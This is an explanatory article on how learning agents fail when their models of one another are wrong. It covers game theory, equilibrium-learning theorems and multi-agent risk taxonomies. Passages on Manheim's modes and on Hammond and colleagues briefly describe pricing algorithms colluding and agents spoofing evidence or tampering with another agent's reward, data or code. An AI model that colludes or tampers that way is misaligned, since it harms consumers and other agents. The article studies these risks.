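# Failure modes of multi-agent learning when agents hold imperfect models of one another

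## Models of other agents and what counts as a failure

Multi-agent learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies software agents that learn from experience while other agents are learning too. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and pursues an objective. Examples include bots that set prices in online shops, poker programs, controllers that charge electric cars and language models that negotiate for a customer. How well each agent does depends partly on what the others do, so it has to predict them. Whatever it uses to predict another agent, explicitly or implicitly, is its model of that agent. Such models are always partly wrong, and the errors can cause harm even when nobody intends any.

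Poker illustrates why the errors are unavoidable. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number of possible deals in two-player Texas Hold'em without betting at about 2.8 trillion. A simplified version of the game with betting has a complexity of around 10^18, hundreds of thousands of times as much, because the players make choices. Each bet depends on cards that the other player cannot see and on a guess about how that player will react, and a bluff exploits that guess. No agent can hold a full description of such an opponent, so it uses a simplified one. Markets and road traffic are less tidy than poker, so the simplifications there have to be cruder.

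### Games, best responses and equilibrium

The terms used here come from game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions. A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A player with a pure strategy always chooses the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and a strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

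A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff, given what the others do. If u(s, t) is a player's payoff when it plays s and its opponent plays t, then s is a best response to t when u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every alternative s′. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

Two games recur in this subject. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects held separately each choose whether to stay quiet (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). The first number in each cell of the table is player 1's payoff.

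| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

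Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows one side of a coin; player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here, because the loser always wants to switch. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Showing heads then earns player 1 an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and showing tails earns 1 − 2q. Player 1 is indifferent between them only when q is one half. Likewise, player 2 is indifferent only when player 1 shows heads with probability one half. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half, and each earns zero on average.

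In the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, Osborne (2004) separates two assumptions behind equilibrium. Each player chooses the best action given its belief about the others, and that belief is correct. When people or programs depart from equilibrium, at least one of these assumptions has failed. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if every player maximises its payoff given its beliefs, knows its own payoffs, and knows which strategies the others have chosen, then those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, because a player who knows the others' choices and maximises against them is playing a best response.

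The players need not know one another's payoffs or that the others are rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, a player is at an equilibrium even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that her opponent is of an irrational type. More is required when a mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about a player's choice rather than deliberate randomization. Two players must then know each other's payoffs, rationality and expectations. With three or more, the expectations must be common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), and any differences between the players' probabilities must come only from differences in information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

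Osborne justifies the assumption that players hold correct beliefs by appealing to their long experience. Each player has met many opponents from a large population, knows how a typical one behaves, and treats every encounter in isolation. Learning agents often don't fit this description well. They may face the same partner thousands of times, their actions change what that partner does next, and in some games mutual prediction is provably impossible.

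The harm done by a wrong prediction depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it does none, because defection is the best response to either action; Osborne notes that a player who cooperates there is not maximising its payoff, whatever it believes. In matching pennies, a small error is enough to lose. If player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads 60 per cent of the time, its best response is to show heads always, with an expected gain of 0.2 per round. If player 2 actually shows heads 40 per cent of the time, player 1 loses an average of 0.2 per round instead. Always showing heads also makes player 1 predictable, and an opponent that notices can show tails every time and win 1 per round.

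Prediction also matters in the prisoner's dilemma when the game is repeated. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 30 and constant defection earns 13 (4 in the first round, then 1 in each of the other nine). Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, constant defection earns 40. An agent that mistakes tit-for-tat for an unconditional cooperator will defect every round, expecting 40 but earning 13.

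### Explicit and implicit models

Many learning agents never form a belief about anyone's strategy. They use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. Over time its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, shifts towards actions that have paid well. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and after each step it makes the correction

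Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. The bracket measures how far the result differed from the estimate. With one agent in an environment whose rules never change, and with every action tried in every state without end, the estimates converge on the true values under suitable settings of α.

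That formula contains no term for other agents, but the agent still models them in a loose sense. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) distinguish explicit from implicit modelling. An explicit model uses some of the history of play to predict something about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general type. In fictitious play, a simple method from 1951, the agent assumes that its opponent will choose each action as often as it has in the past. A more elaborate agent assigns probabilities to a list of candidate strategies and revises the probabilities after every round. An implicit model makes no such prediction. Instead, the other agent's behaviour affects something else, such as the Q-values, where its influence is mixed with that of everything else that affects reward. An explicit model's assumptions are easier to inspect,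 and different planning methods can share the same model. Implicit models can make use of the interplay between predicting and acting.

A naive learner is an agent that learns as if the others were a fixed part of its environment, even though they are learning too. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call the resulting instability non-stationarity, because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others, which keep changing. In matching pennies, when player 2 shows heads with probability q, showing heads is worth 2q − 1 to player 1. If q drifts from 0.7 to 0.3, that value falls from 0.4 to −0.4, although the rules of the game have not changed. An estimate based on the earlier rounds would still favor heads, which now loses on average. Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies when a second agent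 is learning.

The prisoner's dilemma shows a less obvious version of the same fault. Suppose a naive learner keeps no memory of earlier rounds and assumes its partner cooperates with a fixed probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Defection therefore looks better by 1 at every value of p, so the learner defects. But p may depend on the learner's own conduct, as it does when the partner plays tit-for-tat, and the model leaves this out. Two naive learners can settle into mutual defection, earning 1 each per round when mutual cooperation would earn them 3 each.

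Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the known remedies by sophistication. Some algorithms ignore the problem and treat shifts in the other agents' behaviour as noise. Others forget old experience to keep up with recent changes. Some prepare responses to a chosen class of opponents, and some learn a model of the particular opponent they face. The most sophisticated use what the survey calls theory of mind, and assume that the opponent is also reasoning about them. These algorithms need assumptions about how the opponent reasons, and those assumptions can also be false.

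### How the models go wrong

The crudest error is to leave other agents out of the model. Manheim observes that many systems treat other agents as noise or assume that no adversary exists. This simplification is reasonable when the environment doesn't adapt to the agent, but it fails once another agent's choices respond to its own.

An agent that models the others may still mistake their goals. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of a predator that must decide whether its prey is trying to minimise the predator's reward, playing an equilibrium strategy, or acting as a teammate. The predator should behave differently in each case. An agent can just as easily misjudge how rational the others are. Early chess programs assumed a flawless opponent, but researchers later found that a program could do better by exploiting the limits of real opponents. Albrecht and Stone report an estimate,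 fitted to a large body of human play, that people reason through only about one and a half steps of "I think that you think". Another assumption, that an opponent always does the same thing in the same situation, rules out both deliberate randomness and mistakes.

Many modelling methods also assume that the other agent will not change during the interaction. Albrecht and Stone note that learning opponents and humans easily violate this assumption. They describe modelling a changing agent as notoriously difficult, since there is almost no limit on what another agent might do.

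The last error is harder for an agent to detect because its model fits everything observed so far. An agent that has always cooperated with tit-for-tat has seen only cooperation in return, just as it would have with an unconditional cooperator. The two differ only in how they would respond to defection, so more observations of mutual cooperation cannot distinguish them. When an agent spreads probability over several candidate models, the probabilities rank the candidates against one another but do not show that any of them is right. Albrecht and Stone note that a model that holds all the probability may still be "almost arbitrarily incorrect", provided it did not rule out what actually happened. If none of the candidates describes how the other agent really behaves, the model is misspecified, and the agent may never find out. Statistical tests can reject a bad model, but they do not show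 what is wrong with it or how to fix it.

### Goodhart's law and Manheim's five modes

An agent's wrong model of another agent does not always count as a failure. To define when it does, Manheim starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops tracking its goal once it is optimised. The goal is the outcome somebody wants, and the metric is the quantity the agent optimises instead. For example, exam results are a fair guide to learning until schools teach to the exam.

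Manheim's earlier work with Scott Garrabrant separated four ways this happens to a single agent. In the regressional case, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores partly selects for high noise. In two other cases, optimisation pushes the system to extremes, where factors the model omitted may dominate despite being harmless in ordinary conditions, or where the system may cross a threshold beyond which it follows different rules. In the causal case, the agent acts on something that was only correlated with the goal, and its intervention breaks the correlation.

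Other agents can bring about any of these. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can achieve good outcomes in some scenarios behaves in ways that harm its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. Malice is not required, nor does the system as a whole have to break down, and the definition applies to any kind of learning method. Manheim then names five modes:

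- **Accidental steering.** Several agents together move a shared system into a harmful state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Each push might have been safe alone, but the sum carries the system to the extremes where metric and goal part.
- **Coordination failure.** Agents clash or waste effort although their goals are compatible. Each may, for example, raise its share of a resource by spending what it needed to put the resource to use.
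- **Adversarial optimisation.** An opponent with a good model of the victim seeks out the cases where the victim's metric misleads it.
- **Input spoofing and filtering.** An opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence, so that the victim learns a relation between actions and results that does not hold.
- **Goal co-option.** An opponent controls the computer system on which the victim runs or relies, and alters its reward, data, labels or output. The metric no longer tracks the goal because somebody has tampered with it, or with what the victim does about it.

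Manheim's failure modes overlap. His example of accidental steering is overfishing, in which separate fleets each see only their local stock and together cause a collapse, and he also describes it as a type of coordination failure. Momentum ignition, a trading tactic that lures other traders into buying or selling, counts as adversarial optimisation if the trades are genuine and as spoofing if the trader posts orders only to cancel them. The modes are best read as ways an agent can be harmed, and one incident can involve several of them.

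### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures differently, by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, as when one driver keeps left and another keeps right. Conflict occurs between agents whose objectives differ but overlap, and covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as between firms that should be competing. Hammond and colleagues cite findings that the adoption of adaptive pricing algorithms by German fuel stations, which became widespread from 2017, raised margins by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors.

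They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these modes: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (groups acquiring goals or abilities that no member has) and security weaknesses. Harm from an agent's incompetence or vulnerability, rather than from competent pursuit of its objective, falls under these factors. They find Manheim's focus on over-optimisation helpful for some of the factors but say it does not neatly capture all seven.

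The schemes classify outcomes in the two small games very differently. Hammond and colleagues count mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as conflict, since 3 each beats 1 each. In a single round, it is hard to call this a failure under Manheim's definition, because each player's defection raises its own payoff given what the other does. Two agents with perfect models of each other would still both defect. When only one player defects, Manheim's definition applies, because the victim gets 0 where defecting would have earned it 1, and so has harmed itself through what the other did. This outcome is not conflict in the strict sense of Hammond and colleagues, because no change could help the victim without lowering the defector's payoff of 4. Both classifications also hold when a player loses every round of matching pennies to an opponent that has worked out its habits. One of Manheim's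 failure modes covers that player's problem, while Hammond and colleagues would look for it among the risk factors.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable. Agents that want the same thing mostly need to know what the others will do, so better predictions should help them. If their interests diverge, accurate predictions may only help them exploit one another.

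### Is the list of five complete?

Manheim describes the five modes as "conceptually complete", with three stated limits. First, the examples mostly involve two parties, or several individually harmless ones, and leave out indirect manipulation and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system. Second, the list excludes factors that compound a failure, such as a feedback loop in which a crime-prediction system sends more police to an area, the extra police record more crime, and the records seem to confirm the prediction. Third, it excludes failures that do not directly involve over-optimising a metric, such as bias absorbed from training data.

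Even with these limits, the claim is stronger than the argument for it, because Manheim lists the modes without deriving them from an exhaustive division. One could divide them by whether any agent intends harm. If none does, the agents damage a shared system or get in one another's way; if some agent does, it acts through its own play, the victim's evidence or the victim's machinery. This division covers many cases, but it assumes the definition of failure. Collusion falls outside that definition because the colluding agents benefit while others are harmed. Manheim mentions it only in passing, alongside payments between agents that can create or magnify the other modes.

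*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, provides a harder test of Manheim's list. It names several dozen ways in which groups of language-model agents, or the arrangements for governing them, can fail. Many of these failures fit the list easily. Agents that jointly exhaust a finite resource are steering a shared system, agents that act on inconsistent readings of the same task are failing to coordinate, and a party that poses as many independent counterparties is spoofing its victim's evidence.

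Other failures fit Manheim's list badly. In what Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistaken output spreads as other agents accept it as input. The receiving agent has taken in false evidence, as in spoofing, but nobody falsified it on purpose. In false consensus, agents reinforce a shared wrong conclusion, either because they run on the same underlying model and make the same errors or because each defers to apparent agreement. Both cases can satisfy Manheim's definition, since an agent does worse because of what others did. One could call false consensus a Goodhart failure, with agreement as the metric and truth as the goal, and class it as accidental steering, but that category would then cover almost any unintended harm. The list is therefore useful for failures in which optimisation pulls a metric away from its goal, but it doesn't cover everything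 that goes wrong between agents.

Opponent shaping is also hard to classify, but for a different reason. An agent that uses it chooses its own play to influence what another agent learns. It gives the other agent true evidence and never alters that agent's reward or code. If the aim is to exploit the learner, the closest category is adversarial optimisation, though the shaper creates a new weakness, while the opponent Manheim describes mostly finds an existing one. Hammond and colleagues discuss opponent shaping as a possible way out of conflict, because an agent can also use it to teach a partner to cooperate.

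## When learners can predict one another well enough to reach equilibrium

Osborne justifies assuming correct beliefs by long experience with many different opponents. Agents that repeatedly face the same few opponents need another justification, and game theorists have looked for one in repeated play itself. In their standard setting, the same players play the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and discounts later payoffs. If the players' initial beliefs meet one condition, they learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Much of the later work concerns whether players who start out ignorant of one another could meet that condition, and the answer depends on the game.

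### Beliefs with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that players can learn to predict one another well enough to reach equilibrium. Each player starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using. A strategy may depend on the whole history of play, so an opponent that learns still follows a single strategy, provided its way of learning stays the same. Each player chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under its belief. After every round, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate strategy's probability by the probability that strategy assigned to the observed move, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

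The condition is that beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player assigns positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

A player can learn to predict its opponent even if it initially gives the opponent's true strategy only a small probability w. The player's belief gives any sequence of moves at least w times its true probability, and a forecaster who was badly wrong again and again would break that limit. In a game with two actions, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast of the next move misses the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most 50 ln(1/w). This bound is about 345 rounds for a w of one in a thousand and about 3,450 for a w of 10^-30, so even a tiny w can lengthen learning but doesn't prevent it. When w is zero, the model is misspecified and the bound no longer applies.

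Once players forecast one another accurately, each player's best response to its forecasts is nearly a best response to what the others will do, so their play comes close to equilibrium. For any small number ε, with probability one, there is a time after which play stays within ε of an ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its own. The forecasts need to be right only about moves that actually occur, and beliefs about what would follow other moves can stay false for ever. The visible play still matches that of an equilibrium, because one can construct a second set of strategies that produces the same play but in which the others would respond to a player's deviation as that player believes.

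Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) retell in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round t and then defect forever, or defect forever as soon as anybody defects earlier. The round t can also be "never". Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, its best response is also a strategy of this kind. After a defection everyone defects forever, so defecting is best. Before any defection, the player only has to decide when to defect first. If it is sure that its partner will start in round 10, and it is reasonably patient, it should start in round 9 and earn 4 in that round instead of 3. Two players who give every strategy of this kind some weight therefore have a grain of truth about each other.

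The players end up either both defecting or both cooperating forever. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual defection earns each player 1 per round and mutual cooperation earns 3. Which outcome they reach depends on their initial beliefs, so players who predict each other accurately can still end up in mutual defection, which Hammond and colleagues count as conflict.

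### Nachbar's obstacle

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that no belief is broad enough to contain a grain of truth about every possible opponent. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will show heads or tails, there is an opponent who always shows heads when the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and always shows tails otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

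Each player must therefore limit its belief to some set of strategies, but the opponent's best response may lie outside that set. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple case. Each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability q in every round, but considers every value of q possible. A player would learn q if its opponent really behaved like that. But neither player does, because a player who thinks heads even slightly more likely than tails strictly prefers one of its own actions and plays it for certain.

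The first rounds of matching pennies are an example. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. Suppose both start by considering all values of q equally likely, and show heads when they are indifferent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows | heads | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails | tails |
| Player 2 shows | heads | tails | tails | tails | tails | tails | heads |
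| Winner | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Player 2 loses rounds 4 to 6 because it has still seen player 1 show heads more often than tails. Before round 6 it puts the probability of heads at 4/7, although player 1 is certain to show tails. More data will not correct the forecasts, because no fixed probability of heads, q, describes an opponent who is certain to show heads in some rounds and tails in others. With these beliefs, Bayesian learning amounts to fictitious play, which extrapolates past frequencies. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

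The general theorem covers much richer beliefs. Nachbar supposes that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those that depend only on the last few rounds, or those that a computer program can carry out. Ideally, players would learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies, and each player would have a conventional best response to its belief. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then imply that they reach equilibrium. Nachbar adds that the sets should not be chosen with the equilibrium already in mind. They should not depend on the payoffs, they should be symmetric across players and actions, they should include pure strategies, and if they include a strategy they should also include trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

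In matching pennies, no beliefs satisfy all of these conditions. Let s be any pure strategy in player 1's set. Player 2's set then contains a strategy that computes s's next move and plays the opposite. Against it, s loses 1 in every round, while tossing a coin would lose nothing on average. If player 1 could learn to predict this opponent, it would discover that s was a mistake, so s cannot be a best response to a belief that allows such learning. Randomised strategies are ruled out too, because a mixture is optimal only if every pure strategy in it is optimal. The same conclusion holds for rock-paper-scissors and for battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. If the players are impatient enough, it also holds for every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative).

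For example, suppose two players are each certain that the other remembers only the last three rounds. To work out which three-round strategy its opponent is using, a player needs a much longer record. But a player that uses this record is remembering more than three rounds, which its opponent had ruled out.

Nachbar claims only that failure "cannot be ruled out" and does not estimate how likely it is. Players can still predict each other if their beliefs happen to fit one another's strategies, as in any equilibrium, but such beliefs already contain part of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. The later version of the theorem also covers players who optimise only approximately and randomise as they do so.

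### Matching pennies with uncertain payoffs

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in games like matching pennies, when rational players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, no learning rule or set of beliefs, even one suited to the particular game, lets them predict one another well enough to reach equilibrium. In the paper's example, the winner gets an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides of the coins the players show. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize, though their tastes stay fixed throughout the game.

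Suppose that in matching pennies, player 2 has been alternating heads and tails, and player 1 predicts tails and shows tails to match. If player 2 predicts well, it foresees this and shows heads, so player 1's prediction is wrong. Any forecast that leads one player to a definite action gives the other a definite reply, and the game has no pair of definite actions that both players would stick to. Both players can therefore predict well only if they randomise.

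A rational player randomises only when its actions are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose player 2 earns 1.1 instead of 1 when it wins by showing tails, and let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads. Tails is worth 1.1p − (1 − p) to player 2, and heads is worth (1 − p) − p. These are equal only when p is 20/41, or about 0.488, so player 2 will randomise only if it forecasts exactly that value. Its forecast depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories (4^10), and so at most that many possible forecasts. But player 2's payoff for winning with tails could have been any number in a continuous range, so the probability that one of these forecasts exactly equals the required value is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds.

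James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse because they might settle into an elaborate but predictable pattern of rewards and threats. Foster and Young rule this out because, in their game, one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Either player can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a coin. If both forecast accurately for a long stretch, neither can expect much more than zero, so neither can noticeably favour one action without letting the other exploit it. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch, which again requires exact indifference and so has probability zero.

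Their theorem applies to any two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, once small private variations are added to the payoffs. Whatever the players' beliefs and however patient they are, for almost every draw of the payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. Learning to predict here means only that the average squared error of a player's forecasts falls to zero, so occasional bad forecasts would not count as failure.

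Foster and Young point out that in fictitious play the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach one half each, as in equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other round by round. An outside observer might therefore notice nothing wrong. The losses largely cancel when both players learn in the same crude way, but not when one player has worked out the other player's learning rule.

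The argument also relies on players who stop randomising at the slightest difference in payoff. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, mentions a result by Yuichi Noguchi in which players who have carefully chosen beliefs and respond smoothly and only nearly optimally do approach an approximate equilibrium, even in games of this kind. That makes the impossibility result less worrying for real agents, most of which act with some noise, though the beliefs in Noguchi's result are far from those a naive designer would pick.

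### Learning only what is actually played

Norman replies that Nachbar's theorem requires players to be able to learn too much. Consider a game in which both players earn 2 if player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, 1 each if they do the reverse, and nothing if the coins match. Nachbar's argument pairs a player who always shows heads with an opponent who does the same, and requires the player to be able to learn this. But the opponent also earns nothing this way, so if both players optimise and learn to predict each other, this course of play never happens, and their beliefs can exclude it without harm. Norman requires only that players be able to learn the play that their own optimising produces, and proves that this weaker requirement still leads to approximate equilibrium.

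Whether players can meet it depends on three numbers. The first is the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single fixed action. The second is the most a player can earn from a fixed action when the opponent plays a best response to it, breaking ties against the player. The third is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold a player to when the player best-responds. The values below are for player 1 and are the same for player 2.

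| Game | Guaranteed by a fixed action | Fixed action, self-interested opponent | Minmax payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Heads-tails coordination game | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nachbar's theorem applies in full strength to games where the guaranteed payoff is below the minmax payoff for each player, which covers the first two rows. Norman's weaker requirement fails only in a smaller class, named MM*, where the payoff against a self-interested opponent is also below the minmax payoff for each player. MM* includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but not battle of the sexes or coordination games in general. Even in MM*, Norman proves failure only for players who are not too patient. A related result shows that learning fails in the larger class, however patient the players are, if all nearly optimal play involves randomising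 after every history.

In coordination games, players with quite crude beliefs can reach equilibrium. Suppose the players succeed when they choose the same action, each knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of recent rounds, and each considers all such strategies equally likely. They can randomise until their actions happen to match and then repeat that match forever, and each will come to expect this of the other. They must know the limit on memory, because without one an opponent could always start behaving in a new way. They may also settle on a poor match if that is the one they reach first.

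### Reflective oracles

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) looked for a set of strategies large enough to contain its own best responses. The natural candidate, all strategies that a computer program can carry out, fails because if each program predicts the other by running it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes.

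A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that ends the regress. A program can query it about whether a given program, on a given input, produces a given output with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. The program being asked about may itself query the oracle. For example, a program might query whether it will output heads with probability above one half, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be false, so the oracle must answer yes half the time and no half the time, which makes the probability of heads exactly one half.

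A player can also use the oracle to choose a best response. The player builds a program that outputs heads with probability above one half exactly when heads is worth more than tails, then asks the oracle about that program. If the two are worth the same, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that fit every player's predictions. The oracle therefore supplies the exact randomisation that Foster and Young's players could reach only by luck.

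Wyeth and colleagues extended the 2016 work by showing that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle includes all ordinary computable strategies, a broad prior belief over the whole class, and a best response to that belief. Players who hold this belief have a grain of truth about one another, and in a known repeated game with computable payoffs they converge to approximate equilibrium, even in matching pennies. The 2016 paper had suggested, but not proved, that the oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Its main result concerned players who know neither the game nor their opponents and who use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting as if it were true. For any computable game, the probability that each of these players' strategies is within ε of a best response approaches one.

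These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's argument requires the players' sets to contain pure strategies that match their randomised ones, and Wyeth and colleagues note that deterministic best responses may be missing from their class. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs in a continuous range, so it could fail for every computable payoff, because a random draw from such a range has zero probability of being computable.

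Reaching equilibrium this way requires computation that no actual agent can perform. No program can act as a reflective oracle, although some oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but with no indication of how close it is. The players must also share the same oracle, because the consistency conditions can have several solutions and a common oracle selects one for everybody. Sharing an oracle is a mild form of the advance coordination that Nachbar wanted to avoid, and separately built agents would have no obvious way to arrange it.

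### Language models that sample from their beliefs

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this line of theory to agents built on language models. Kalai and Lehrer's players maximise expected payoff exactly, but language models instead sample their actions from a distribution, and experiments that Kang cites find that their choices often fail to match the probabilities they state. Kang therefore models an agent that, at each point, samples one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it.

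Sampling can lower an agent's expected payoff while the agent is unsure. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss is no more than the probability that two independent draws would disagree. An agent that gives one hypothesis probability 0.9 and another 0.1 loses at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 relative to the best response to its full belief. The loss shrinks to zero as the evidence singles out one hypothesis, or several that call for the same response. Kang proves that if every player samples this way, play eventually stays close to an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. A similar guarantee holds when agents must also learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.

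The theorem depends heavily on its premises. The agent chooses from a finite menu of opponent strategies that must include the opponent's true strategy, and play must reveal enough to rule out alternatives that would call for a different response. Kang also excludes Norman's class MM*, which includes matching pennies. The theorem shows that sampling need not prevent convergence when agents already have a grain of truth, but it gives no reason to expect that independently developed agents will have one.

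Kang also analyses agents that look only one round ahead, predicting the next move and choosing the best reply. They can reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but they cannot support equilibria that depend on future rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent defects whatever move it predicts. An agent that attributes a complete strategy to its partner can predict that defecting once would earn it 4 now and 1 in every later round, so it may keep cooperating to earn 3 per round.

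To test this, Kang ran Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, under three decision rules in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game of competing marketing promotions. The first rule let the model play as usual. The second, called social chain of thought, made it predict the next move before replying. Under the third, the model picked an opponent strategy from the menu, and a simulation then selected the candidate reply with the highest payoff. According to Kang, the results confirmed the theory: predicting one move ahead was often enough to reach a single-round equilibrium, but sustaining cooperation over time required reasoning about whole strategies.

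All of these games were self-play, with the same model and rule on both sides. Two copies that choose from the same menu can easily have a grain of truth about each other. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the claim about planning ahead than for a claim about markets of agents from different developers. The simulation step also did part of the reasoning for the model, so success under that rule is not evidence that the model would plan as well unaided.

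### Learning without a model of the others

Some learning methods need no beliefs about other players. They aim for low regret. A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned over all past rounds, given the moves the others made, minus what the learner earned. Suppose player 2 showed heads in 60 of 100 rounds of matching pennies. Always showing heads would have earned player 1 a total of 20. If player 1 earned 5, its regret is 15. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls to zero or below, whatever the others do.

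A simple way to achieve this is to give each action a weight and choose actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After every round, the learner multiplies each action's weight by exp(η × the payoff that action would have earned), where η is a small positive number. With K actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, expected regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln K / 2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The bound does not require a grain of truth and holds even against an opponent designed to defeat the learner's forecasts. The learner must randomise, because an opponent who knew a deterministic rule could counter it in every round.

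If all players have low regret, their play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an imagined mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part. Given what it has been told, no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light is the usual example. In the heads-tails coordination game above, a mediator could toss a coin to choose between the two successful combinations, giving each player an average of 1.5. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the coin links the players' choices and in a Nash equilibrium each player randomises independently. But every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

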